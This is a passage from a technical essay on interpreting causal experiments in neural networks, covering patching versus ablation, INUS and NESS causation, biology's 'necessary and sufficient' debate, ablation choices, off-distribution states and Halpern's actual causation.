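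A third head produces the full pattern. Let C subtract 2 from the score on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, rather as the negative name movers lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small, and set the threshold at 1. When C is at its clean value, the network needs both A and B, because one of them alone gives 2 − 2 = 0. When C is at its corrupted value, either is enough. Writing "C" for "C is at its clean value", the right answer appears exactly when

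$$(A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } (A \text{ and not } C) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } C).$$

A is now an INUS condition in the strict sense, and C's absence matters in the same way as the absence of a sprinkler.

In the standard experiments, corrupting A in the clean run lowers the score from 2 to 0, so A is necessary. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 2, so A is sufficient. The same holds for B. In logic this would be a contradiction, since A cannot be necessary if B guarantees the behaviour without it. The experimental results are consistent because C is active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted run. A reader told only that "A is necessary and sufficient" would not know that the two results came from different backgrounds.

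Mackie also says that a causal question is incomplete until someone specifies a field. "What causes influenza?" can mean "What distinguishes people who catch it from everyone else?" or "Why do only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill?" Choosing a corrupted prompt specifies the question in a similar way. The heads that detect a repeated name can count as causes if the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names, but not if it only swaps Mary and John.

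In the threshold-1 network, it is hard to say what caused the right answer on one clean run. Mackie suggests that "A caused P" usually implies that no separate sufficient condition was present on that occasion. But A and B were both present and each was sufficient, so by this standard neither caused the answer. Mackie acknowledges that the basic account does not fit some special cases.

Courts have the same difficulty when two people each start a fire, the fires merge, and either would have destroyed the house. Under the traditional but-for test, an act is a cause only if the house would have survived without it, so neither person is liable. The legal scholar Richard Wright built on Mackie and the legal theorists Hart and Honoré to propose the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element in a sufficient set (*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*). Fumerton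 and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars think this improves on Hart and Honoré's account. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, defends the NESS test against critics and argues that the but-for test fails as the only test of causation.

With the prompt, the weights and the other components as background, both heads are causes under the NESS test in both two-head networks. With a threshold of 1, each head is sufficient by itself, so it is a necessary element of the set that contains only that head. With a threshold of 3, the sufficient set is {A, B}, and both heads are necessary to it. This matches the graded effects better than "necessary" or "sufficient" did. However, the test still concerns only whether the answer passes the threshold. If A adds 3, B adds 1 and the threshold is 2, B is not a necessary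 element of any sufficient set, so it does not count as a cause of the answer even though it raised the score.

The word "necessary" in "a necessary part of a sufficient set" can also be misleading. Suppose the threshold is 3 and an idle head, K, could be made to write 2. The set {K, B} would then also be sufficient, so A is replaceable. But B alone still doesn't reach the threshold, so A is not redundant in {A, B}. Mackie therefore says that a part only has to be non-redundant, and Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, uses "non-redundant" in his definition.

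Noising and denoising one head are the two extreme cases of the NESS test. Denoising tests whether the set containing only that head is sufficient. Noising tests whether the head is a necessary element of the set containing every component. Neither covers the sets in between, where a head might matter only together with two or three others. Testing every subset takes four runs for two heads, but about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit. To support a NESS claim about one head, however, researchers need only find a set of components that restores the behaviour in the corrupted run, then show in a second run that the set fails without the head.

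### Why patching and ablation can disagree

The examples so far compare clean and corrupted values, but researchers often test sufficiency by patching and necessity by ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two tests then depend on different quantities.

The theorem concerns a network that chooses between two ways of handling an input according to whether a score is positive or negative. Several components, which Khemais calls carriers, contribute to the score:

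$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly carrier $i$ is active on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is how much a unit of that activity moves the score, and $s_0$ is everything else. Take a donor input $x_d$ with a positive score and a receiver input $x_r$ with a negative one. Patching replaces $\alpha_i(x_r)$ with $\alpha_i(x_d)$ in the receiver's run, and ablation deletes the carrier's term. The score therefore changes by

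$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_d) - \alpha_i(x_r)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_r).$$

The effect of patching depends on the difference between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends only on the carrier's level at the receiver. Either intervention flips the decision if it makes the receiver's score positive.

As a corollary, every carrier can be sufficient without any being necessary. Suppose there are two or more carriers with $\beta_i = 1$, each with a level of 1 on the donor input and −½ on the receiver input, and the receiver's score is −1. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the decision, but ablating any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the decision unchanged. A carrier can also be necessary without being sufficient. If its level is −3 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing,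 but ablating it adds 3 and flips the decision.

Khemais distinguishes patching from ablation by whether the edit changes a single run or the weights behind every run. This difference seems less important to me for a single carrier, because Khemais also proves that deleting the carrier's contribution from the weights has the same effect as overwriting its activation with the reduced value. In five trained networks, the results of these two edits never differed by more than 0.000008 logits. Patching and ablation give different results because patching inserts the donor's value and ablation inserts zero.

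Patching and ablation also concern different outcomes. Patching tests whether the donor's value can produce the donor's decision, while ablation tests whether the receiver's decision requires the receiver's value. "Sufficient but not necessary" suggests that both results are about the same behaviour, as they were in the two-head networks. To compare sufficiency and necessity for one behaviour, a researcher should also corrupt or ablate the component in the donor's run.

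Khemais found the same disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values from a list of key-value pairs. A marker indicates whether a token is the real key or a coded version that the network must decode first. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP from one format to the other flipped the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the weights behind that output left 57% of answers in the receiver's format correct, so the MLP was dispensable on most inputs, but far from all.

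The formulas are exact only if the contributions sum to the final score and removing one leaves the others unchanged. The first condition holds in Khemais's small networks because they have no normalisation before the output. But ablating a head changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, and Khemais found that the simple theory predicted the network's answers less well as this interaction grew. In a larger model, the measured effects would combine the difference between contrast and level with the changes that the ablation causes in other components.

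### The dispute in biology

Biologists use the same two words for experiments that remove or activate genes and neurons. Nature (2018) reported that about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience contain the phrase "necessary and sufficient", in an article about a paper by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara, who wanted biologists to drop it. In logic, the phrase links two descriptions of the same things. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, meaning that all squares have them and every shape that has them is a square. A gene that triggers a process is not related to the process in this way.

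The Yoshiharas suggested "indispensable and inducing" instead, according to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *The phrase "necessary and sufficient"* (2018). They also think very few discoveries meet the strict standard. The Neurocritic's blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) reports that they accept only three command neurons (single cells that trigger a whole behaviour), one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

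Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use these words as shorthand for experimental results, not as definitions. "Necessary" means that the process stopped when they removed the gene's function, and "sufficient" means that the process occurred in excess, or somewhere new, when they added it. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient do not think that it would work by itself in a test tube of water.

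This is a good defence in genetics, where everyone knows the unstated background is a living organism. It is weaker for neural networks because their background changes from one experiment to the next. "Sufficient" might mean that a component restores the behaviour in a corrupted run, or that a circuit produces it with everything else ablated. In the three-head network, even the ordinary pair of tests used two backgrounds, which led to incompatible conclusions about A. The words can mislead unless the researcher also reports the prompts, the replacement values and the state of the other components.

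New words would help less. "Indispensable" has the same problem as "necessary", because with a threshold of 1, head A is dispensable only as long as B works. "Inducing" is better than "sufficient" because it suggests a trigger, which clearly needs something else to act on. But Heimersheim and Nanda's "sufficient to restore" already conveys this dependence and describes the experiment more closely.

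Anderson and Sternberg accept one of the Yoshiharas' points. If activating a population of neurons produces a behaviour and silencing the same population stops it, different neurons may be responsible for the two results. They recommend calling the neurons necessary and sufficient "as a population". Claims about groups of heads need the same qualification. With a threshold of 1, A and B are necessary as a pair, although neither is necessary individually. Neuroscientists can rarely test single cells, but interpretability researchers can patch each head separately, so they have less reason not to check which heads are responsible.

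Causes can also be permissive or instructive. Petrol is permissive because a car needs it to run, but a full tank doesn't make the car go faster than half a tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder changes the speed. Khemais's formulas suggest a rough equivalent in networks. A component with the same large output on both prompts may, like petrol, be essential under ablation but have no effect under patching. A component whose output differs between the prompts can determine which answer the network gives.

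Both sides agree that a negative result is weak evidence, since other genes or cells may compensate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. Several studies had argued that it was unnecessary for retrieving memories, and researchers who relied on them might never have discovered that activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. The paper concludes that such a region is dispensable only under a defined set of conditions. Anderson and Sternberg add that the brain can adapt during the days or weeks an animal may take to recover from a lesion, and that quick, reversible silencing sometimes reveals effects that lesions miss. A network's weights don't adapt during a run, although its later layers can still respond to the damage.

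Other critics doubt that necessity and sufficiency are worth aiming for. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, points out that a behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only jointly, and that neuroscientists almost never know all of them. Someone who activates one brain area usually cannot see the state of the areas downstream, so a slightly different experiment may give a different answer. Interpretability researchers can record every downstream activation, but they still have to find out which ones matter, and Lindsay's conclusion that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim" applies to them as well.

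Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017), makes a more basic objection. When neuroscientists say that a circuit is sufficient for an animal's behaviour, they have shown only that activating the circuit is sufficient for *them* to produce it. The objection also applies to denoising, where the researcher supplies head A's clean output ready-made and the right answer appears. Four runs fully show how the answer depends on A and B, but not how either head computes its 2. Gomez-Marin also objects that most such claims are averages over trials and animals, which is easier to fix in a network because every prompt has its own repeatable result.

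## If the behaviour fails, did the frozen component produce it?

If a researcher overwrites the output of one head and the model stops naming the indirect object, the head may have been producing all or part of the answer, but the behaviour could also have failed for other reasons. The replacement may put the later layers in an off-distribution state, which no ordinary prompt produces and training didn't prepare them to handle. It may insert false information, such as a vector that points to Alice in a sentence about Mary and John. Or the head may provide general support that nearly every behaviour needs, in which case the model would have failed at unrelated tasks too.

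### What each replacement removes and adds

In a simple example, a component outputs a single number, $a$. The right answer is "True" on half the prompts, where $a = 3$, and "False" on the other half, where $a = 1$. The later layers compute $Y = a - 2$, so the network outputs 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The damage from an ablation is the mean squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs across the prompts.

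| Ablation | Value inserted | Removes | Adds | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component writes, including any part that never varies | A value the component never writes, here a strong signal for "False" | 5 |
| Mean | 2 | The differences between prompts | A compromise that may match no prompt | 1 |
| Resample | 3 or 1, at random | The link between the output and this prompt | A definite signal from some other prompt, here wrong half the time | 2 |
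| Optimal | The least damaging constant, here 2 | The differences between prompts | As little misleading information as a constant allows | 1 |

With zero ablation, the output is −2 on every prompt, so the squared errors are 9 and 1. With resample ablation, the squared error is 0 when the random value is right and 4 when it is wrong.

Each of these replacements destroys the same information about the prompt, because none of the inserted values depends on it. Yet zero ablation does five times as much damage as mean ablation, so losing that information can account for at most a fifth of the damage from zero ablation.

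### Deletion and spoofing

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers were using. Spoofing is the insertion of false information about the input. It may cause the network to process the input as though it were a different one. If the inserted information conflicts with what other components carry, the network may also process the input in a way it never processed any training example.

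To isolate deletion, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component. They require a replacement that is statistically independent of the input, which they call total ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Patching from a matched sentence does not, because the two sentences share most of their words and the patched value can still give some of the original input away. Optimal ablation is the total ablation that does the least damage. It replaces component $A$ with the constant

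$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated prediction is from it. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start at the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

No total ablation can do less damage on average than replacing the component's output with the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, picks a value without regard to the prompt, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by many constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that minimum to spoofing.

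Across all attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 33.0% as much damage on the indirect-object task as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage from the usual methods comes from something other than lost information.

The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different random names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

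Optimal ablation also has limits. The constant can carry information about the task, even though it carries none about the particular prompt. If Mary were the right answer on 90% of the prompts, a constant that favoured Mary would do little damage. The definition also doesn't require $a^*$ to be a value that the component ever produces.

The term "spoofing" is also too broad. Suppose a component writes 5 on every prompt and the later layers rely on it. Zero ablation breaks the network, while optimal ablation inserts 5 and changes nothing. Li and Janson's accounting would therefore attribute the entire loss from zero ablation to spoofing, even though the component had been supplying the 5.

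### Whether a component is there and whether it varies

A network may need a component's output but not need it to vary between inputs. In that case, zero ablation does damage, but fixing the output at its average does not.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced every head's attention pattern with its average over a task's training texts. They did this in the base and large versions of three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The heads still moved text-dependent information between words, but how much each position attended to the others no longer depended on the text. They then trained a small classifier on top of each altered model, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Across six tasks, scores fell by an average of 8% relative to the intact models. They conclude that pretrained transformers depend less on attention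 than people had thought.

They also tried zeros in place of the average patterns, which shows how much of that conclusion holds. The scores below are for RoBERTa-base. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task | Intact | Average pattern | Zeros | Share of the loss under zeros that the average pattern avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
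| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

Finding names depends heavily on attention, but that attention hardly has to adapt to the text. A researcher might therefore call attention dispensable after trying only average patterns, or essential after trying only zeros. A fixed pattern works well here partly because positions attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours in about 90% of the averaged patterns. For judging implication, a fixed pattern is only slightly better than no attention, so most of what attention contributes there depends on the text.

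Although the average loss was 8%, this model lost a third of its score on grammaticality. The average probably also understates the damage to the original computation, because each classifier could learn to work with the altered representations. The loss was greater when the models had to predict hidden words, the task most of them were trained on. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are so specialised for this task that they adapt poorly to any change. They cite ELECTRA, which was trained differently and whose log-perplexity score fell by only 0.44, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the others. But ELECTRA started at −3.51 and the others at around −2, so its score had less room to fall. The loss may instead be greater because predicting words needs attention that responds to the text.

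### The dose of an ablation

Zero and mean ablation sound like fixed procedures, but they displace a component by different amounts on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value on one scale. They take two matched inputs with opposite answers, on which a component has the values $a(x)$ and $a(x')$, and define

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x), \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

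Here $v$ is the replacement value and $\lambda$ is the dose. If the component is 3 on the input being tested and 1 on its partner, then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Leaving the component at 3 gives $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint gives 0, and the partner's value gives −1. A zero clamp (fixing the value at 0) gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(2 - 0)}{-2} = -2,$$

which goes beyond what the opposite input would have done. If the partner is the input being tested, $\Delta$ changes sign and the same zero clamp has a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal that was already there. In the "True" and "False" network, zero ablation therefore reverses the first answer and strengthens the second. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the clamp has displaced the component on every prompt.

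Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, they had found one or two directions that accounted for much of the verdict. A zero clamp has a neutral dose only when the midpoint $m$ is zero, which is rarely the case for units specialised for a task. A mean clamp is neutral on average if the reference set contains both answers equally often, but its dose on single pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced pool gives a dose of roughly +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which is a full swap, with about equal probability.

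In GPT-2 small, mean clamps on two of the name movers had median doses of 0.03 for head 9.6 and −0.00 for head 9.9. But the doses varied much more for 9.6, falling outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9. The same procedure was therefore a harsher test of 9.6 than of 9.9.

Ahmad and colleagues treat doses from −1 to 1 as the range of natural values, which is only roughly right. Suppose the component is 2.6 on one input and 2.4 on its partner, and the mean over all prompts is 2. The mean clamp then has a dose of −5, though 2 may be a common value on other prompts. Conversely, a dose of 0 can be unnatural if the component only ever takes values near 3 or near 1. The dose measures displacement relative to the contrast between two inputs, so finding out whether the network ever reaches the resulting state takes a separate check.

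### Natural values in unnatural combinations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that inserting only values the component really produces can still create a state that does not occur naturally. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes contains every such mixture. Resample ablation runs the same risk when it combines one head's output from a sentence about Alice with other heads' outputs from a sentence about Mary.

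Grant and colleagues then tested three common interventions on language models:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to a state;
- replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as combinations of a few features;
- swapping values between runs along directions found by distributed alignment search, which trains a change of coordinates until the swaps produce the answers that a hypothesis predicts.

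For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural states exceeded the baseline for natural states alone.

Such divergence is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the later computation does not change. Grant and colleagues reserve "pernicious" for divergence that activates hidden pathways (parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs) or that alters behaviour only in contexts the researcher has not tested.

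One of their examples bears directly on whether a failure implicates the frozen component. A network decides between two answers by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

and $h_1 = h_2$ on every natural input. One input produces the state (1, 1, 1, 1), so $y = 1$. Another produces (3, 3, −1, −1), so $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$. The decision flips, exactly as it would if $h_2$ carried the answer. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ always cancel on natural inputs, where the decision depends entirely on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Approximate cancellation would be enough to inflate an effect.

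Another example involves a hidden pathway. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of natural state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the average difference between classes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
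| Class B, second kind, plus the same difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the average difference turns both kinds of B into A, but for the first kind the change depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. The network also shows a risk of mean ablation. The average of the two natural A states activates none of the units, so its score is 0 and the network doesn't classify it as A.

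Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context input to this network. The network still classifies the altered state from the first kind of B as A when the context value is below 0.75, but classifies it as C above that. It would not classify a natural state as C at any context value below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this side effect, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the interventions move the states.

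They also tried to reduce the divergence by training the search to keep altered states close to natural ones with the same meaning. In an artificial task with ten classes, this cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. Less divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states identifies the harmful cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway could activate only when its input exceeded the highest value that input reached on any benchmark prompt, so the model's answers to those prompts stayed the same, but an intervention could still activate it. Liu and Chen then reran each intervention with the pathways switched off to see whether its success had depended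 on them. They did this on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. The study, including tests on unmodified models, covered 1,405,500 interventions.

Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by the chance that it ranks a random success through a planted pathway above a random genuine success, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. On pronouns, successes through the planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

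Their alternative test repeats the intervention while holding each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their natural ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also corrects unusual combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but it was no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

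Interventions optimised by training were especially prone to this error. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of a search's successes depended mainly on pathways planted in the model that drove neurons outside their ranges. Optimal ablation also searches for the value that gives the best result, so it may have a similar weakness, although Liu and Chen did not test it.

In unmodified models, the standard interventions did much better. At most 0.8% of their successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges, and none did when a whole state was simply patched. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most important directions, where about 30% of the successes on verb agreement looked suspicious. To check how informative these low rates are, Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to the models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of the misleading successes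 that involved neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations.

That is good evidence against one kind of error in ordinary patching but almost no evidence against the other. We can also conclude little from it about zero or mean ablation, because Liu and Chen studied interventions that produced the opposite answer, not ablations that made a behaviour fail.

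### Is an off-distribution result still a causal fact?

An ablation that puts the network in an off-distribution state can still satisfy all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, so its result is as causal as any other. It shows what the later layers would do on these prompts if the component wrote this value, which is sometimes what a researcher needs to know. For example, an engineer who plans to delete a head to save computation should test the network with that head's output set to zero, even if the resulting states are off-distribution, because the deleted head will contribute zero in use. Liu and Chen likewise accept computation outside the natural range when the claim is only that an intervention can control behaviour.

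Explaining ordinary behaviour requires a different fact, which is how the result would change if the component had written another value that it might write on an ordinary input. In the network with cancelling parts, changing $h_2$ alone would reverse the decision, but differences between natural inputs never affect the decision through $h_1$ and $h_2$. Explaining why the network gave its answer requires knowing about $h_3$ and $h_4$, which the test on $h_2$ doesn't reveal.

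The objection has some merit, because a state is only natural relative to some set of inputs. Liu and Chen estimated the natural ranges from the same templated prompts they intervened on. A state that never occurs in short sentences about kings and queens may be common in computer code. Researchers who dismiss a result as off-distribution should therefore say which inputs they compared it with.

### Controls

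Any large enough change to the residual stream can damage the output, partly because it rescales everything else at the next normalisation. The drop from freezing a chosen head should therefore be compared with the drop from freezing random heads in nearby layers, matched so that they change the residual stream by a similar amount. If the chosen head were no different from 20 such controls, it would do more damage than all of them about 5% of the time (1 in 21). Random heads may also matter to the task, so this control tests whether the chosen head matters more than others, not whether it has any effect. Hassid and colleagues made a similar comparison. Replacing the attention patterns of the heads that seemed to depend least on the input did less damage than replacing those of a random selection, at every fraction of heads they tried.

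**Several replacement values.** Different replacements fail for different reasons, so the pattern across them is more informative than any one result.

| Zero | Mean | Value from an input with the opposite answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The later layers need a constant part of the output, or zero puts them in an off-distribution state |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The behaviour needs something that varies between inputs, but not what distinguishes these two |
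| Works | Works | Fails | The component can mislead the network, but the network does not need it |

The last pattern is easy to misread. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a logit difference of 3. Setting that contribution to zero leaves 1, so the answer is still right. Replacing it with −2 leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. The swap shows that false information from this head can outweigh the contributions of all the other components, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If all three replacements make the behaviour fail, the failure doesn't depend on one particular value, but each replacement could still have created an unnatural combination with the other components.

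A researcher can test graded doses before setting a component to 0. If its natural value is 3 on one input and 1 on the other, the doses could be 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. If performance declines over that range, the behaviour probably depends on differences within the component's ordinary range. If performance holds steady down to 1 and collapses at 0, the failure comes from a value that neither input produces. Ahmad and colleagues tested doses from 1 to −7 and found that most later components responded almost in proportion to the dose between 1 and −1, but the response levelled off beyond −1, so results from extreme doses are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary ones.

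To find out whether a component supports many tasks or has a more specific role, a researcher can freeze it in the same way while the model does an unrelated task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects or predicting ordinary text. Some tasks may be more fragile than others, so it is better to compare each drop in performance with the drop from freezing random components on the same task. A head that causes an unusually large drop only when the model has to name the indirect object is a better candidate for a specific role than one that does so on every task.

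A head can do one specific job that several tasks share. The induction heads in GPT-2 small help to detect a repeated name, and they might also help the model continue a repeated list. If freezing them made the model fail at both tasks, that wouldn't show that they support the model's behaviour in general. The comparison should therefore include some tasks that need the proposed operation and others that resemble the original prompts but don't need it, such as sentences with two names in which neither is repeated.

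## If the behaviour survives, was the frozen component idle?

Sometimes a researcher freezes a head and the model still names the indirect object as well as before. The head may be irrelevant to the task. But another component may already have been doing the same work, so that either one was enough. Or another component may have changed its output after the freeze and compensated for the loss.

Three small networks show why a single ablation can't distinguish these cases. Each has two components, A and B, and outputs $Y = 2$ on the prompt.

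| Network | Intact | A set to 0 | B set to 0 | Both set to 0 | A set to 0, B held at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: $Y = B$, with A = B = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Duplicate: $Y$ is the larger of A and B, with A = B = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacement: $Y = A + B$, with A = 2 and B = 2 − A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to 0 changes nothing in any of them. Ablating both components reveals more. If $L$ is the drop in output that an ablation causes, the interaction of two ablations is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

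$$I(A,B) = L(A \text{ and } B) - L(A) - L(B).$$

In the Idle network the interaction is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, because removing A has no effect even when B is also removed. In the Duplicate and Replacement networks it is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A positive interaction means that removing both components lowers $Y$ by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Interactions can also be negative. If $Y$ were the smaller of A and B, removing either or both would lower it by 2, giving 2 − 2 − 2 = −2.

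GPT-2 small shows a positive interaction on the indirect-object task. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The interaction is the same in the Duplicate and Replacement networks, so joint ablation cannot distinguish them. Holding B at its original value can, as the last column of the table shows. This preserves the behaviour in the Duplicate network, where B was already writing 2, but prevents the repair in the Replacement network, where B was writing 0.

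### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers described both cases, overdetermination and preemption, long before anyone ablated a network. In overdetermination, several causes operate together and each is enough to produce the outcome. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. In preemption, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates because something stops the other. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines preemption in roughly this way. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's by shattering the bottle before his can hit it.

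The term "overdetermination" is used in different ways. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) applies it to any recognised cause that fails the but-for test, which would cover Suzy's throw in both stories. The narrower usage is more helpful here because the two stories call for different experiments.

In both stories the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test implies that she didn't break it. Ablating one component is a but-for test too. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a test that handles preemption better. Take a causal model $M$ and a set of background circumstances $u$, which for a network would be the prompt. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if

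1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both occurred;
2. there is some other value $x'$, and some set $W$ of variables with actual values $w$, such that $\varphi$ fails when $X$ is set to $x'$ and $W$ is held at $w$;
3. no smaller part of $X$ satisfies the other two conditions.

In symbols, the middle condition is

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi.$$

Halpern describes the variables in $W$ as "frozen at their actual values". In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The model has variables for each throw and each hit. Billy's rock hits the intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit it. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Billy's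 throw is not a cause by this test, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

It seems arbitrary to hold Billy's rock at "did not hit" in a world where nothing stops it from hitting. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges this and explains that the purpose is to isolate causation along one path by fixing the variables off it.

The last column of the table applies this test to A, with B as the set $W$ and $Y > 1$ as the outcome. A passes in the Replacement network but fails in the Duplicate network, because B's actual value is enough to keep $Y$ at 2. In that network, the definition treats A and B jointly as the cause, and each as part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. In the Idle network, B alone is the cause, and the minimality condition rules out adding A.

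The earlier definition in Halpern and Pearl (2005), *Causes and Explanations*, also allows contingencies that never happened, such as Billy not throwing. It therefore needs an extra condition to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause. Ablating A after removing B uses such a contingency, whereas holding B at its clean value uses only what happened in the intact run.

Path patching holds the other heads at their clean values, which amounts to trying one large set $W$. Therefore, if a head's direct effect is big enough to change the outcome, the head is an actual cause by Halpern's definition, even if its total effect is zero.

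Whether a component counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model contains. According to Halpern and Pearl, two closely related models can give different answers about whether C caused E. They regard this as a virtue because people can then argue about which model is better. Without variables for whose rock hits, Suzy's and Billy's throws are interchangeable. Likewise, if an MLP makes up for a lost head and the researcher holds only the other heads fixed, the head can look idle.

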